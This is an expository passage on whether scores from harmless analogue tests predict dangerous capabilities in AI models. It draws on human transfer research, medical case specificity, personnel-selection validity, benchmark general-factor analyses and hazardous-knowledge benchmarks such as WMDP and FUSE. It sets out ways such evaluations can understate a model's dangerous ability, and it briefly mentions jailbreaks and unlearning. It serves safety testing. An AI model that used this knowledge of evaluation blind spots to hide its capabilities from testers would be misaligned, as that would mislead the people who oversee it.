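In the experiments described so far, the solver sees the whole problem at once. *Grounding Before Generalizing* (Xiang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used a task in which the solver has to explore. A virtual room contains seven levers and a locked door. In each attempt, the solver moves two levers and tries the door, and it has 30 attempts to find all three combinations that open it. In a *common cause* room, moving one particular lever frees three others, and moving any of those three then unlocks the door. In a *common effect* room, moving any of three levers frees the same fourth lever, which then unlocks the door. The other three levers in each room do nothing.

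The researchers compared the results of GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2 with those of 80 people in a 2018 study. When the models received the room as text, they needed fewer attempts than people on average, although DeepSeek's advantage could have been due to chance. Gemini found all three combinations every time, while 65 per cent of people found all three.

The researchers then gave each model the solutions from an earlier room that had the same structure but levers arranged differently. The human figures come from people who had experience with an earlier room.

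| | Attempts without earlier room | Attempts with earlier room | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.7 | 13.9 | 33% fewer |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 7.3 | 19% fewer |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 12.9 | 18% fewer |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 19.4 | 17.3 | 10% fewer |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 17.4 | 10% more |

Only the changes for people and Gemini were statistically significant. People benefited immediately, finding their first combination in 5.0 attempts instead of 9.0. No model found its first combination significantly faster. Gemini and DeepSeek improved only on the second combination, where Gemini's average fell from 3.3 attempts to 1.1.

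Xiang and colleagues conclude that people can apply an abstract structure immediately in a new room, while models first have to connect it to the levers there, a step they call *grounding*. They also offer a simpler explanation, that the models' delay may partly reflect *in-context learning*, the general tendency of models to adjust to whatever has already appeared in their prompt. After the first success, the prompt contains a working example from the new room.

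There are other reasons to be careful. The models only read a list of old solutions, whereas the people had learned by doing, so some of the human advantage on the first combination may have come from knowing how the game works. Knowing the structure also helps little at the start, because it does not identify which of the seven new levers matter. It becomes very useful after the first success, when a solver who knows that the room has a common cause can keep the first lever and change only the second. Even a sensible solver might therefore show some of the delay that the researchers treat as a weakness.

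Presentation greatly affected some models' performance. When GPT-5.2 received pictures as well as text, it needed 24.1 attempts instead of 15.8, and with pictures alone it rarely found all three combinations in the common effect rooms. Gemini still succeeded every time. The levers worked the same way in all these versions, so a tester who used only pictures would have greatly underestimated GPT-5.2's ability to find causes.

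### Potemkin understanding

Examiners ask a student a few questions about a subject and assume that someone who answers them correctly understands the rest. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that this works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways.

A haiku has lines of five, seven and five syllables. Suppose that people who get this wrong believe either that the pattern is five, eight and five, or that any three-line poem is a haiku. One question is then enough to test a person's understanding, because only someone who knows the right pattern will reject a poem with lines of five, eight and five syllables. But a language model might have learned to reject lines of eight syllables while accepting lines of six, and it would then pass the test without understanding haiku.

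To state this generally, let *f* be a solver's interpretation of a concept, which marks every possible example as valid or invalid, and let *f*\* be the correct interpretation. A *keystone* is a smallest set of questions *S* such that

if a person's *f* agrees with *f*\* on everything in *S*, then *f* = *f*\*.

Keystones are sets of questions about a concept that a person can answer correctly only by understanding it. A model has *potemkin understanding* if it answers all the keystone questions correctly but gets other questions about the concept wrong. The name refers to Potemkin villages, false fronts made to look like real settlements. Keystones written for people are sure to work on models only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do.

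To measure this, the researchers took a correct definition as the sign that a model seemed to understand a concept. They asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and DeepSeek R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use them. The models defined the concepts correctly 94 per cent of the time. When they had given a correct definition, they still failed 40 per cent each of the tasks that involved producing an example and those that involved editing one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when judging whether an example was valid, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 because it doubles the figure so that pure guessing scores 1.

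In a separate test, models produced an example and later judged whether it was valid. On a scale from 0 (perfect consistency) to 1 (no better than guessing), GPT-4o scored 0.64, while the step-by-step reasoning models o3-mini and R1 scored 0.03 and 0.04. By early 2025, reasoning models almost never contradicted themselves in this way. They did worse when each model wrote new questions related to one it had answered correctly, answered them and graded the answers. On a similar scale, o3-mini scored 0.66 and R1 scored 0.50.

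Mancoridis and colleagues answer two objections. The first is that defining a concept is too weak a test of understanding, since teachers also want to see a student apply it. When they also required several correct applications, the models did only modestly better on further questions. The second objection is that the tasks may also be too hard for people. They respond with examples of mistakes that a person who understood the concept would not make, but these are weaker evidence than scores from a human comparison group.

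That second objection is serious, because people also fail to use things they can state. Novick and Holyoak's students could recall the garden method but not apply it, and Bassok and Holyoak's physics students rarely used their formula in algebra. If many people who can define the sunk cost fallacy cannot reliably spot it, a definition is not a keystone even for people. The objection does not undermine the theoretical point, but the measured rates may be weaker evidence of a difference between people and models than the paper suggests.

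The measurements concern false alarms, but misses can arise for the same reason. GPT-4 failed simple grid puzzles when the blank was moved, yet solved more complicated ones in the usual layout. A teacher can usually assume that a student who fails a simple question will fail a harder one on the same topic. Failing a task that looks simple to people is weaker evidence about a model than about a student.

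### When the analogue is harder than the target

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a model could attack a widely used industrial control program. To keep the test harmless, the tester invents a fictional program with its own commands and writes a short manual for it. The model may have read thousands of pages about the real program, including reports of past flaws, but it has only the manual for the fictional one. It could fail the analogue and succeed at the target for the same reason that GPT-4 was better at addition in base 10 than in base 9. The tester changed only the surface features, but this replaced material that is common in the training data with material that appears nowhere in it.

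Conversely, the analogue score would be too high if the target were rarer than the analogue in the training data, for example because a developer had filtered out the hazardous documents or because the necessary details had never been public.

Testers can estimate how much a fictional setting lowers a model's score by using two harmless versions of a task, one about a real, well-documented system and the other about a fictional system with the same structure. If a model succeeds at 80 per cent of the first and 50 per cent of the second, the fictional setting has lowered its score by 30 percentage points. A score of 50 per cent on a fictional stand-in for a dangerous system then probably understates how well the model would do on the dangerous system itself, provided that system is about as well documented as the harmless real one. The drop may differ between subjects, so this correction is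 rough, but it is better than assuming there is no drop.

Varying the help can also show why a model failed. If a hint about the relevant method raises the score, the model had missed the similarity between the problems. If documentation, code or a few practice rounds raise it, the obstacle was probably unfamiliar material. GPT-3's gumball plans illustrate a third kind of failure, in which the model correctly matches the parts of the two problems but still cannot make the solution work. This third kind is closest to the inability a safety tester is looking for, although a newer model may not share it.

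## How well one task predicts another across people

Thorndike and Woodworth suggested a neater way to look for transfer than training people, which was to give a group two tests and calculate the correlation between the scores. A correlation runs from −1 through 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match). If getting better at one task makes people better at another, people who are good at one should tend to be good at the other.

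They knew that a correlation could come from inborn talent instead of transfer, but thought the absence of one ruled transfer out. Part of their evidence was unpublished work by Naomi Norsworthy, who had found no correlation between accuracy at noticing misspelled words and accuracy at multiplication.

Practising one task can improve another even when scores on the two are uncorrelated across people, if those who practise the first started out worse at the second. Suppose a clinic prescribes balance exercises, which make people walk more steadily, only to patients who walk badly. Each hour of exercise adds 10 points to a patient's exercise score and 5 to their walking score.

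| Patient | Walking score before | Hours of exercise | Exercise score after | Walking score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 55 | 0 | 20 | 55 |
| Ben | 65 | 0 | 20 | 65 |
| Cara | 45 | 2 | 40 | 55 |
| Dev | 55 | 2 | 40 | 65 |

Cara and Dev each gained 10 points in walking, so the training transferred. But afterwards the correlation between exercise and walking scores was exactly zero. Something similar happens in any school that gives extra lessons to its weakest pupils.

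Selection can also hide a relation between abilities. Thorndike and Woodworth relied partly on Clark Wissler's tests of students at Columbia University. If a university admits people who are good at either languages or mathematics, few of its students will be bad at both, so the two abilities will look less closely related among them than in the general population.

### Why mental tests correlate

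Norsworthy's result was not typical of what came later. When psychologists give many mental tests to a large and varied group of people, nearly all the correlations are positive. People with large vocabularies, for example, also tend to be good at continuing number series. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a single *general factor*, *g*, explains most of this. In its simplest form, his model is

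score on a test = *a* × *g* + *s*,

where *a* is how strongly the test depends on the general factor and *s* is everything peculiar to that test. If *g* and the scores all have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their values of *a*. Tests with values of 0.7 and 0.6 correlate at 0.42.

Spearman sometimes described *g* as mental energy. But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson showed that the same pattern of correlations would appear without any single cause if each test drew on many small abilities and any two tests shared some of them. So it is safest to treat the general factor as a summary of the correlations, whatever produces them.

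A general factor can exist even though training transfers poorly, for the same reason that sauce marks could predict bread marks in the cookery class. Practice at a memory exercise mostly raises the *s* for that exercise. It leaves roughly unchanged whatever makes someone good at most tests, which probably includes genes, health and years of schooling.

### Doctors and their cases

The general factor is a reason to expect some predictive carry-over between almost any two mental tasks. In medicine, researchers found surprisingly little.

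In the 1970s, groups at Michigan State University and McMaster University looked for a general skill of clinical problem-solving by watching experienced doctors and medical students examine actors playing patients. *Research in clinical reasoning* (Norman, 2005) recounts that students and experts used much the same method. They thought of several possible diagnoses within minutes, then gathered information to confirm or exclude them. The experts just thought of better diagnoses. Success on one case poorly predicted success on another, with typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3. At a correlation of 0.2, results on one case account for only 4 per cent (0.2²) of the variance in results on another.

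Arthur Elstein, Lee Shulman and Sarah Sprafka published the Michigan research in *Medical Problem Solving* (1978). Elstein called the finding *content specificity* because he thought a doctor's success depends on knowing about the disease in question. *Evidence base of clinical diagnosis* (Elstein and Schwarz, 2002) restated this view, concluding that accuracy depends less on strategy than on mastery of content. Many researchers now prefer the term *case specificity*, which doesn't imply a particular explanation.

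Knowledge of diseases can't be the whole explanation, because performance also varies when the disease stays the same. Schmidt and Mamede (2020), in *How cognitive psychology changed the face of medical education research*, note that performance on one case fails to predict performance on another even within a single specialty. *Clinical Reasoning*, a review, reports little consistency between problems with the same diagnosis. Dory, Gagnon and Charlin (2010), in *Is case-specificity content-specificity?*, describe a 1985 experiment in which trainee doctors saw the same case played by two different actors. Agreement between the accuracy of their two diagnoses was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

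Written examinations show the same thing on a larger scale. *How specific is case specificity?* (Norman, Bordage and colleagues, 2006) analysed the results of 6,342 graduating medical students in Canada, whose examinations each contained about 35 cases. About 80 per cent of the error variance (the variation that obscures a student's overall ability) came from differences between questions about the same case, so a student who answered one question about a patient correctly could easily get the next one wrong.

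Some of this is noise. People misread questions, guess or get tired, so a single question measures skill poorly. Reliability is the correlation between a score and a repeat of the same measurement. If two case scores each have a reliability of 0.5, an observed correlation of 0.2 between them corresponds to a correlation of 0.2 ÷ √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.4 between the underlying skills. A tester can average out noise by running the same task many times, which is much easier with a model than with a doctor, but repeating one case doesn't test skill on a different case.

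Turnbull, Danoff and Norman (1996) studied an oral examination with a morning and an afternoon session. The examiners agreed acceptably well, but the consistency of candidates' results between sessions was only 0.30 to 0.47, so disagreement between examiners does not seem to be the main reason results vary. Circumstances can also affect performance. *The importance of theory and method* reports that physicians reasoned significantly worse about a case of angina when researchers added distracting features, but found no significant difference for a case of diabetes.

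Performance that is case-specific can still depend partly on general ability. Wimmers, Splinter and colleagues (2007), in *Clinical competence*, found low to moderate correlations between students' final scores in ten hospital disciplines, but they needed both specific knowledge and a general ability to explain the scores. In another study, which Dory and colleagues cite, content-specific factors accounted for 43 to 54 per cent of the variance in clinical examination scores, and transferable skills for 13 to 16 per cent.

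### Paper towels and mystery boxes

Shavelson, Gao and Baxter (1993), in *Sampling Variability of Performance Assessments*, found much the same problem with practical tasks for schoolchildren, which suggests that it isn't only due to the many separate facts that medicine involves. In one task, pupils tested which of three paper towels absorbs the most water. In others, they used batteries, bulbs and wires to work out what was inside sealed boxes, or ran experiments to see whether sow bugs prefer damp or dry places.

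Some pupils are better than others overall, and some tasks are harder than others for everyone. The first column of figures below shows how much of the variation came instead from particular people doing unexpectedly well or badly on particular tasks. The military data came from men doing parts of their jobs, such as reading gauges in an engine room or measuring distances on a map.

| Group | Variation from person-and-task combinations | Reliability of a single task | Tasks needed for a reliability of 0.8 |
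|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils, hands-on science | 82% | 0.15 | 23 |
| Pupils, mathematics | 49% | 0.21 | 15 |
| Pupils, California's science assessment | 48% | 0.32 | 8 |
| Navy machinist's mates | 60% | 0.19 | 17 |
| Marine Corps riflemen | 55% | 0.12 | 35 |

Again, the raters were not the source of this variation, and one well-trained rater was usually enough. Shavelson and colleagues suggest that the California tasks may have given more consistent results because they told pupils which steps to follow. Even the six sealed boxes, which were about as similar as tasks can be, produced a lot of this variation, so they reject the objection that the tasks were simply too different from one another. They add that a tester who chose only near-identical tasks would no longer be sampling the whole subject.

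A better objection is that most people did each task only once, so an unexpectedly bad result on the sow bugs might reflect the task or just a bad day. *Note On Sources of Sampling Variability in Science Performance Assessments*, a later article by the same researchers, acknowledges this. In their 1993 data, 26 pupils repeated two of the tasks after five months. Of the variation, 59 per cent came from particular pupils doing well at a particular task on one occasion but not the other, and only 32 per cent came from lasting differences in which task suited whom. The pupils were few and nearly all scored high, so these percentages are rough, but they suggest that the table overstates how much the choice of task matters and understates the value of repeating a task.

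The way a task was presented also mattered. Shavelson and colleagues tested 186 pupils on the electrical and sow-bug tasks using four methods: expert observation, graded notebooks, a computer simulation and short written questions. Scores from any two methods correlated at only 0.42 on average. Notebooks were a good substitute for direct observation, with correlations of 0.84 and 0.71 on the two tasks, but the simulation and the written questions were not. The average score out of 6 was 1.85 on the written questions, 3.35 under observation and 3.90 on the simulation. Anyone who relied on the written questions would have underestimated what these pupils could do with real equipment.

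### How many tasks a reliable score needs

A tester can make up for low correlations between tasks by using more of them. Suppose that every pair of tasks in a domain correlates at *r*, and that scores on each task have a variance of 1. Then *r* of that variance reflects what the tasks have in common, and 1 − *r* is peculiar to the task or just noise. Averaging over *n* tasks leaves the common part alone but divides the rest by *n*, because the peculiarities partly cancel out. The share of the average's variance that reflects the common part is therefore

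*r* ÷ (*r* + (1 − *r*) ÷ *n*) = *n* × *r* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*).

This is the *Spearman–Brown formula*. It gives the reliability of the average, which is also the correlation to expect between two averages based on different sets of *n* tasks from the same domain. If tasks correlate at 0.2, then 16 of them give

16 × 0.2 ÷ (1 + 15 × 0.2) = 3.2 ÷ 4 = 0.8.

Four tasks give only 0.5, and it takes 36 to reach 0.9. The formula gives roughly the numbers of tasks in the table above, except for the Marines, where a reliability of 0.12 gives about 30 tasks instead of the table's 35.

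A test with enough questions can reliably measure differences between people, even if those differences explain very little of the variance in answers to individual questions. In the test Dory and colleagues studied, differences between the trainees accounted for only about 2.5 per cent of the variance in answers, but the total score over 159 questions had a reliability of about 0.8.

A reliability of 0.8 sounds reassuring, but it is about predicting another average. Somebody who wants to predict performance on one new task from the same domain will do much worse. With *r* = 0.2, the average of 16 tasks correlates with a single new task at

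0.2 ÷ √(0.2 + 0.8 ÷ 16) = 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4,

and even an average over infinitely many tasks would reach only √0.2, or about 0.45. Much of what decides success on the new task is peculiar to it. This matters for an analogue test, because the danger may lie in one particular target task.

The formula also assumes that the new task comes from the domain the tester sampled. Sixteen driving exercises on dry roads could give a very reliable score for driving on dry roads, but they can't show how well that score predicts driving on ice. That requires testing the same drivers on ice. Shavelson and colleagues therefore think test users must first decide "to what domain" they want to generalise. If a biology test consists of ordinary laboratory work and the target requires hazard-specific knowledge, adding more ordinary laboratory work makes the score more reliable but doesn't make the test any more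 like the target.

### Work samples and ability tests

Employers have a problem similar to that of safety testers, because they have to predict how well someone will do a job from something the person can do in an afternoon. One method is a *work sample*, in which the applicant does part of the job, such as repairing a machine. Another is a test of general mental ability. Psychologists judge a method by its *validity*, the correlation between people's scores and their current or later job performance, usually as rated by a supervisor.

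For more than two decades, the standard figures came from a 1998 summary by Frank Schmidt and John Hunter, which gave validities of 0.54 for work samples and 0.51 for ability tests. *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered both considerably. Validity also varies between workplaces, so the last column shows the range that should contain the middle 80 per cent of workplaces.

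| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Middle 80% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 to 0.66 |
| Test of job knowledge | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 to 0.57 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 to 0.45 |
| General ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 to 0.49 |

Much of the change comes from a correction for *range restriction*. An employer sees the job performance only of the people it hired. If it hired the high scorers, their scores are all similar, and the correlation among them is lower than it would be among all the applicants. When an employer has selected people directly on the test, the usual correction is

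corrected *r* = *U* × *r* ÷ √(1 + (*U*² − 1) × *r*²),

where *U* is the standard deviation of the applicants' scores divided by that of the employees' scores. With *U* = 1.5, an observed correlation of 0.30 becomes 0.43.

In *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (2023), Sackett and colleagues explain that earlier researchers took their values of *U* from studies of applicants and applied them to every study. But about 80 per cent of the studies had tested people already in the job, whom employers had usually chosen in some other way. Sackett and colleagues argue that the right correction for those people is normally small, and that it is better to make none without good information.

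Several psychologists disagree, especially about ability tests. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, identify conditions under which range restriction does matter among existing employees. Sackett and colleagues accept this, but say it matters only if employers hired perhaps one applicant in ten, using a measure that correlates above 0.7 with the test. They think few of the original studies met those conditions. *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* replies that ability tests have long been among the most common hiring tools, so many of those employees may have been selected on one. It also objects that the new estimates ignore job complexity. *Response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection* also rejects the claim that ability tests are much less valid than psychologists had thought.

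Sackett and colleagues replied to Oh and colleagues in *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, saying that they support corrections when the necessary information exists. But many of the original studies do not record how the employees got their jobs, so this part of the argument may never be settled. It was still unsettled in September 2025, when six of the critics published a new defence of the tests (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues (2025), *In defence of cognitive ability testing*).

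Newer data support a low figure for ability tests. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023) used only studies from this century and found a corrected correlation of 0.22 with job performance. In an earlier version of the analysis, which covered 113 studies, the researchers suggested that jobs now involve less manufacturing and more teamwork, where ability matters less to a supervisor's rating.

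The difference between the old and new figures would matter to a safety tester because a lower correlation means more misses, here top performers who score below average on the test. If scores and performance follow the usual bell curve, about 20 per cent of the best fifth of performers would be misses with a correlation of 0.54, and about 31 per cent with a correlation of 0.33.

Work samples predict job ratings poorly partly because supervisors rate what people usually do over months, which depends on effort and on getting along with colleagues as well as on skill. Sackett and colleagues distinguish this *typical performance* from *maximum performance*, the best somebody can do when trying hard for a short time. Tests of dangerous capabilities are about maximum performance, so the validity of work samples probably underestimates how well an analogue could predict what a model is able to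 do. On the other hand, an analogue may predict less well because it leaves out whatever made the work dangerous, whereas a work sample contains the real work.

Employers can predict job performance better by combining different methods. Sackett and colleagues calculate that six methods together, including interviews, an ability test and questions about applicants' past experience, would reach a validity of about 0.61. Each method misses some of what matters for the job, and adding a different kind of test can measure some of what more tasks of the same kind would still miss.

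### Which correlations matter to a tester

This evidence bears more directly on analogue tests than the training experiments do, because safety testers, like examiners and employers, want to know what a score predicts. The low correlations between medical cases are a better reason to distrust a test of one or two tasks than the absence of far transfer in brain training is.

But a correlation also depends on who took the tests. The people in the medical studies were mostly students and doctors, who are much more alike in medical skill than people in general. Suppose that two cases correlate at 0.2 among doctors, and that a researcher adds an equal number of laypeople, who score two standard deviations lower on both cases and among whom the correlation is also 0.2. In the mixed group it rises to

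(0.2 + 1) ÷ (1 + 1) = 0.6,

where each added 1 is the variance or covariance due to the gap between the groups. The cases have not become any more alike, and one case is still just as poor a guide to which of two doctors will solve the other.

The same could happen with AI models. If a tester calculates the correlation between two tasks across a mix of old, weak models and new, strong ones, the correlation may be high mainly because the new models are better at nearly everything. It would then be good evidence that a very weak model will fail the target task, but much less help in deciding whether a new model that scores slightly below its rivals on the analogue can do the target task.

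## How well one test predicts another across AI models

Researchers study how well one test predicts another in AI models much as psychologists do in people. They treat each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test, then check whether models that score high on one benchmark tend to score high on the others. If they do, a model's score on a harmless test may help predict how it would perform on a dangerous task.

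### From a table of scores to a general factor

The usual method is *principal component analysis*. Researchers rescale each column to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that a benchmark with widely spread scores does not dominate the rest. A program then finds the weights that make the sum

*G* = *w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*z*ₖ

vary as much as possible from model to model. Each *z* is a model's rescaled score on one benchmark, each *w* is that benchmark's weight, and the squares of the weights add up to 1. *G* is the first principal component. Its variance divided by the number of benchmarks is the share of all the variation that it explains. If every pair of *k* benchmarks correlates at *r*, the weights are equal and the share is

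(1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*) ÷ *k*.

Twelve benchmarks that correlate at 0.2 would give a share of 27 per cent. At 0.8 they would give 82 per cent.

A single factor typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variation in people's scores on mental tests, according to Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. The share is usually higher for AI models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports 75 per cent for 156 models on ten benchmarks. Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, found 79 per cent on twelve benchmarks, using 96 combinations of a model and a reasoning setting. Krakauer found 90 per cent, but from only 19 models and five benchmarks.

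Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* gives the lowest recent figure, about half. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one general score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Few models have taken all the tests, so Epoch AI estimated missing scores from those of similar models, which may be one reason its figure is lower.

Zhu also left out one benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the others. For four benchmarks that imitate paid professional work, a model's average score on the other eleven explained 77 per cent of the variance, a correlation of about 0.88. Release date and scale alone explained 46 per cent. The eleven included the other work benchmarks, so this was easier than predicting scores on a new kind of task.

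Epoch AI describes two possible explanations for the general factor. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability determines how well a model does at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many separate abilities, and the scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to train each one. Benchmark tables would look much the same in both worlds.

There is slight evidence for the contingent explanation. After removing the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker second component on which Anthropic's Claude models score high. Models that score high on it do relatively well on tasks that involve operating a computer, and relatively badly on vision and very hard mathematics. This pattern fits Anthropic's priorities and suggests that investment in one skill did not carry over fully to the others.

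If a single ability determines a model's skill at every task, it also determines its skill at dangerous ones. But if developers build up each skill separately, the general factor covers the skills they chose to train, and may not extend to dangerous ones they left alone or tried to suppress.

### General capability and hazardous knowledge

One way to investigate this is to add questions about hazardous subjects to the table, as Ren, Basart and colleagues did in *Safetywashing* (2024) with 26 models fine-tuned for conversation. They measured each model's general capability using the first component of scores on twelve ordinary benchmarks, which explained 71 per cent of the variation. They then compared this measure with scores on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a multiple-choice test of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. O'Brien and colleagues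 used the WMDP's biology questions to test their filtered models. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) lists cloning, pathogen handling and toxin synthesis among the test's topics.

| WMDP subject | Published correlation with general capability | The same correlation, using the share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | −0.875 | 0.875 |
| Chemistry | −0.811 | 0.811 |
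| Computer security | −0.860 | 0.860 |

Ren and colleagues wanted a higher score to mean a safer model on every benchmark, so they gave models lower WMDP scores for answering more questions correctly. The negative correlations they published therefore mean that more capable models know more hazardous material. Correlations with the amount of computation used in training were just as strong, at 0.83 to 0.91 with the sign reversed.

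General capability correlated at 0.78 with scores on an ordinary test of graduate-level science and at 0.89 with scores on one of reading long passages, so hazardous knowledge followed general capability about as closely as ordinary knowledge did. Resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to get round a model's safety training, correlated with general capability at only −0.28 to −0.43, so a tester could not have predicted it well from capability.

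However, WMDP is itself an analogue task, so these correlations only show that some harmless questions predict others. Part of the agreement may also come from skill at taking tests, since O'Brien and colleagues found that a solver can guess many of the biology answers from their length. The 26 models also ranged from one with half a billion parameters to some of the best open-weight models of early 2024, and almost any two tests of knowledge would correlate strongly across such a range.

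### Questions closer to misuse

A newer study separates hazardous questions from the general science behind them. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave twelve commercial models 3,773 four-choice questions in biology and chemistry, and classed 3,469 as prerequisite science and 304 as hazard-specific. They also scored 138 questions that reach what they call "enabling or direct specificity".

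Jin and colleagues' names are confusing, because the "general enabling" categories contain the prerequisite science, while the "enabling" subset is the 138 questions closest to misuse. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the models and the average for all twelve.

| Model | All 3,773 questions | 304 hazard-specific questions | 138 questions closest to misuse | Drop from all questions to the 138 |
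|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 67.5 | 60.2 | 50.7 | 16.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.2 | 75.7 | 67.4 | 14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.0 | 78.0 | 71.7 | 12.3 |
| GPT-4o | 68.1 | 69.4 | 63.8 | 4.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79.6 | 79.3 | 78.3 | 1.3 |
| Average of all twelve | 75.7 | 71.9 | 66.0 | 9.7 |

Claude 3 Haiku scored 16.8 points lower on the 138 questions than on the full set, the largest gap in the study. On the 304 hazard-specific questions, the largest drop was 7.3 points, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than on the full set.

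Most of the drop on the 304 questions probably comes from their subject mix rather than from hazard. Nearly nine in ten are chemistry questions, while about half of the full set is biology, which most of the models found easier. The models averaged 71.1 per cent on all the chemistry questions, almost the same as their 71.9 per cent on the hazard-specific ones. The larger drop on the 138 questions is harder to explain this way, although those questions may be more difficult.

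The rankings also changed. Kimi K3 beat DeepSeek V4 Pro by 2.6 points on the full set but trailed it by 10.9 on the 138 questions. A tester who cleared DeepSeek V4 Pro because it scored below Kimi K3 on general science would have cleared the model that scored higher on the material closest to misuse.

Even among these 304 questions, only two are about chemical warfare agents, while 245 are about chemical safety or toxicology. So the study shows how well models' knowledge of general science predicts their scores on multiple-choice questions about somewhat more hazardous topics, but it does not measure anyone's ability to make anything.

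### Why the correlations can mislead

Newer models are larger and have trained on more data, so mixing them with older models inflates the correlations between tests, as mixing doctors with laypeople does. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between benchmarks, and correlations were nearly as high between benchmarks in different subjects as between those in the same subject. It warns, however, that benchmarks covering a wide span of model release dates tend to show higher correlations.

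Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, tried to remove the effect of model size from the correlations between scores on 19 sets of reasoning tasks, using data from a public leaderboard of open models. The average correlation between sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 when Kearns compared how far each model's scores were above or below those predicted from its number of parameters. Some pairs of tasks then had slightly negative correlations.

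Developers seldom publish the size of recent commercial models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. This reduced the leading factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the change is uncertain and could plausibly be anything from a fall of 33 points to a rise of 5. Zhu also points out that adjusting for release date removes real progress, because later models have better data and training.

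In *FUSE*, scores on one set of questions predict scores on another less well when the models are closer in ability. Across all twelve models, the rank correlation between the full set and the 304 hazard-specific questions is 0.93. Without the three weakest models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o), it is about 0.82. For the 138 questions closest to misuse, it falls from 0.83 to about 0.60. Some of this drop is chance, since a score based on 138 questions is uncertain by about four points. But the lower figures are more relevant to a tester comparing a new model with other strong ones.

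There is also less evidence than the number of models suggests. A company may build several models from the same data and methods, and a leaderboard may list one model several times with different reasoning settings. Krakauer adds that different companies train on overlapping text from the internet and aim at the same well-known benchmarks. The twelve models in *FUSE* come from only four developers. Even with twelve independent models, an observed correlation of 0.7 would be compatible with a true correlation from about 0.2 to 0.9.

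For the same reason, it is hard to tell whether the general factor is weakening. In Krakauer's data, the first component of four benchmarks explained 92 per cent of the variation among models from 2023 and early 2024. After models trained for long reasoning appeared, it explained only 64 per cent, but that figure comes from four models. A real decline would matter because it would make analogue scores less informative about the newest models.

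Old tests can make correlations too low, because once most models score about as high as they are ever likely to, the remaining differences are mostly noise. WMDP's biology questions may be close to this point. In Amazon's evaluation of Nova 2.0 Lite, it and the older Nova 1.0 Pro both scored about 82 per cent on them. But on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems with complex laboratory procedures, Nova 2.0 Lite scored 29 per cent and Nova 1.0 Pro scored 15.

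Specialised training can also separate skills that usually go together. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) compares four open-weight models on WMDP's chemistry questions. The two general-purpose models scored 76.5 and 73.3 per cent, while the two built for programming scored 65.9 and 64.6. The models also differ in size, so specialisation may not fully explain the gap.

A developer can deliberately break the correlation between WMDP scores and general ability through *unlearning*, which *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes as further training meant to remove particular knowledge from a finished model. One such method lowered WMDP scores while leaving general ability largely intact. The review cautions that a lower score does not prove the hazardous ability is gone.

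### From a correlation to the chance of a miss

Even a correlation of 0.7 can leave a considerable risk. Suppose that scores on an analogue and ability at its target have a joint normal distribution across models, so that each follows a bell curve. Both are in standard units, where 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. A new model scores −1 on the analogue, and models become dangerous when their ability at the target reaches 0.

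If the correlation is *r*, models with this analogue score have an average target ability of −*r*. They vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). To be dangerous, a model must be *r* above the average for its score, which is

*r* ÷ √(1 − *r*²)

standard deviations. With *r* = 0.7 this comes to 0.7 ÷ 0.714 = 0.98, and about 16 per cent of a normal distribution lies farther above its average than that. The last column repeats the calculation for a model that scores −2.

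| Correlation | Chance that a model scoring −1 is over the line | Chance that a model scoring −2 is over the line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2% | less than 0.01% |
| 0.7 | 16% | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 28% | 12% |

If the analogue had no predictive value, the chance would be 50 per cent. For a model that scores −1, a correlation of 0.5 therefore lowers the chance by less than half, and a correlation near Epoch AI's median of 0.73 lowers it to about one in seven. A very low score is much more reassuring than a moderately low one.

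The position of the danger line matters as much as the correlation. As models improve, their average ability rises, but the ability needed to cause harm may stay the same. If the line is half a unit *below* the current models' average and the correlation is 0.7, a model that scores −1 has a 39 per cent chance of being over the line.

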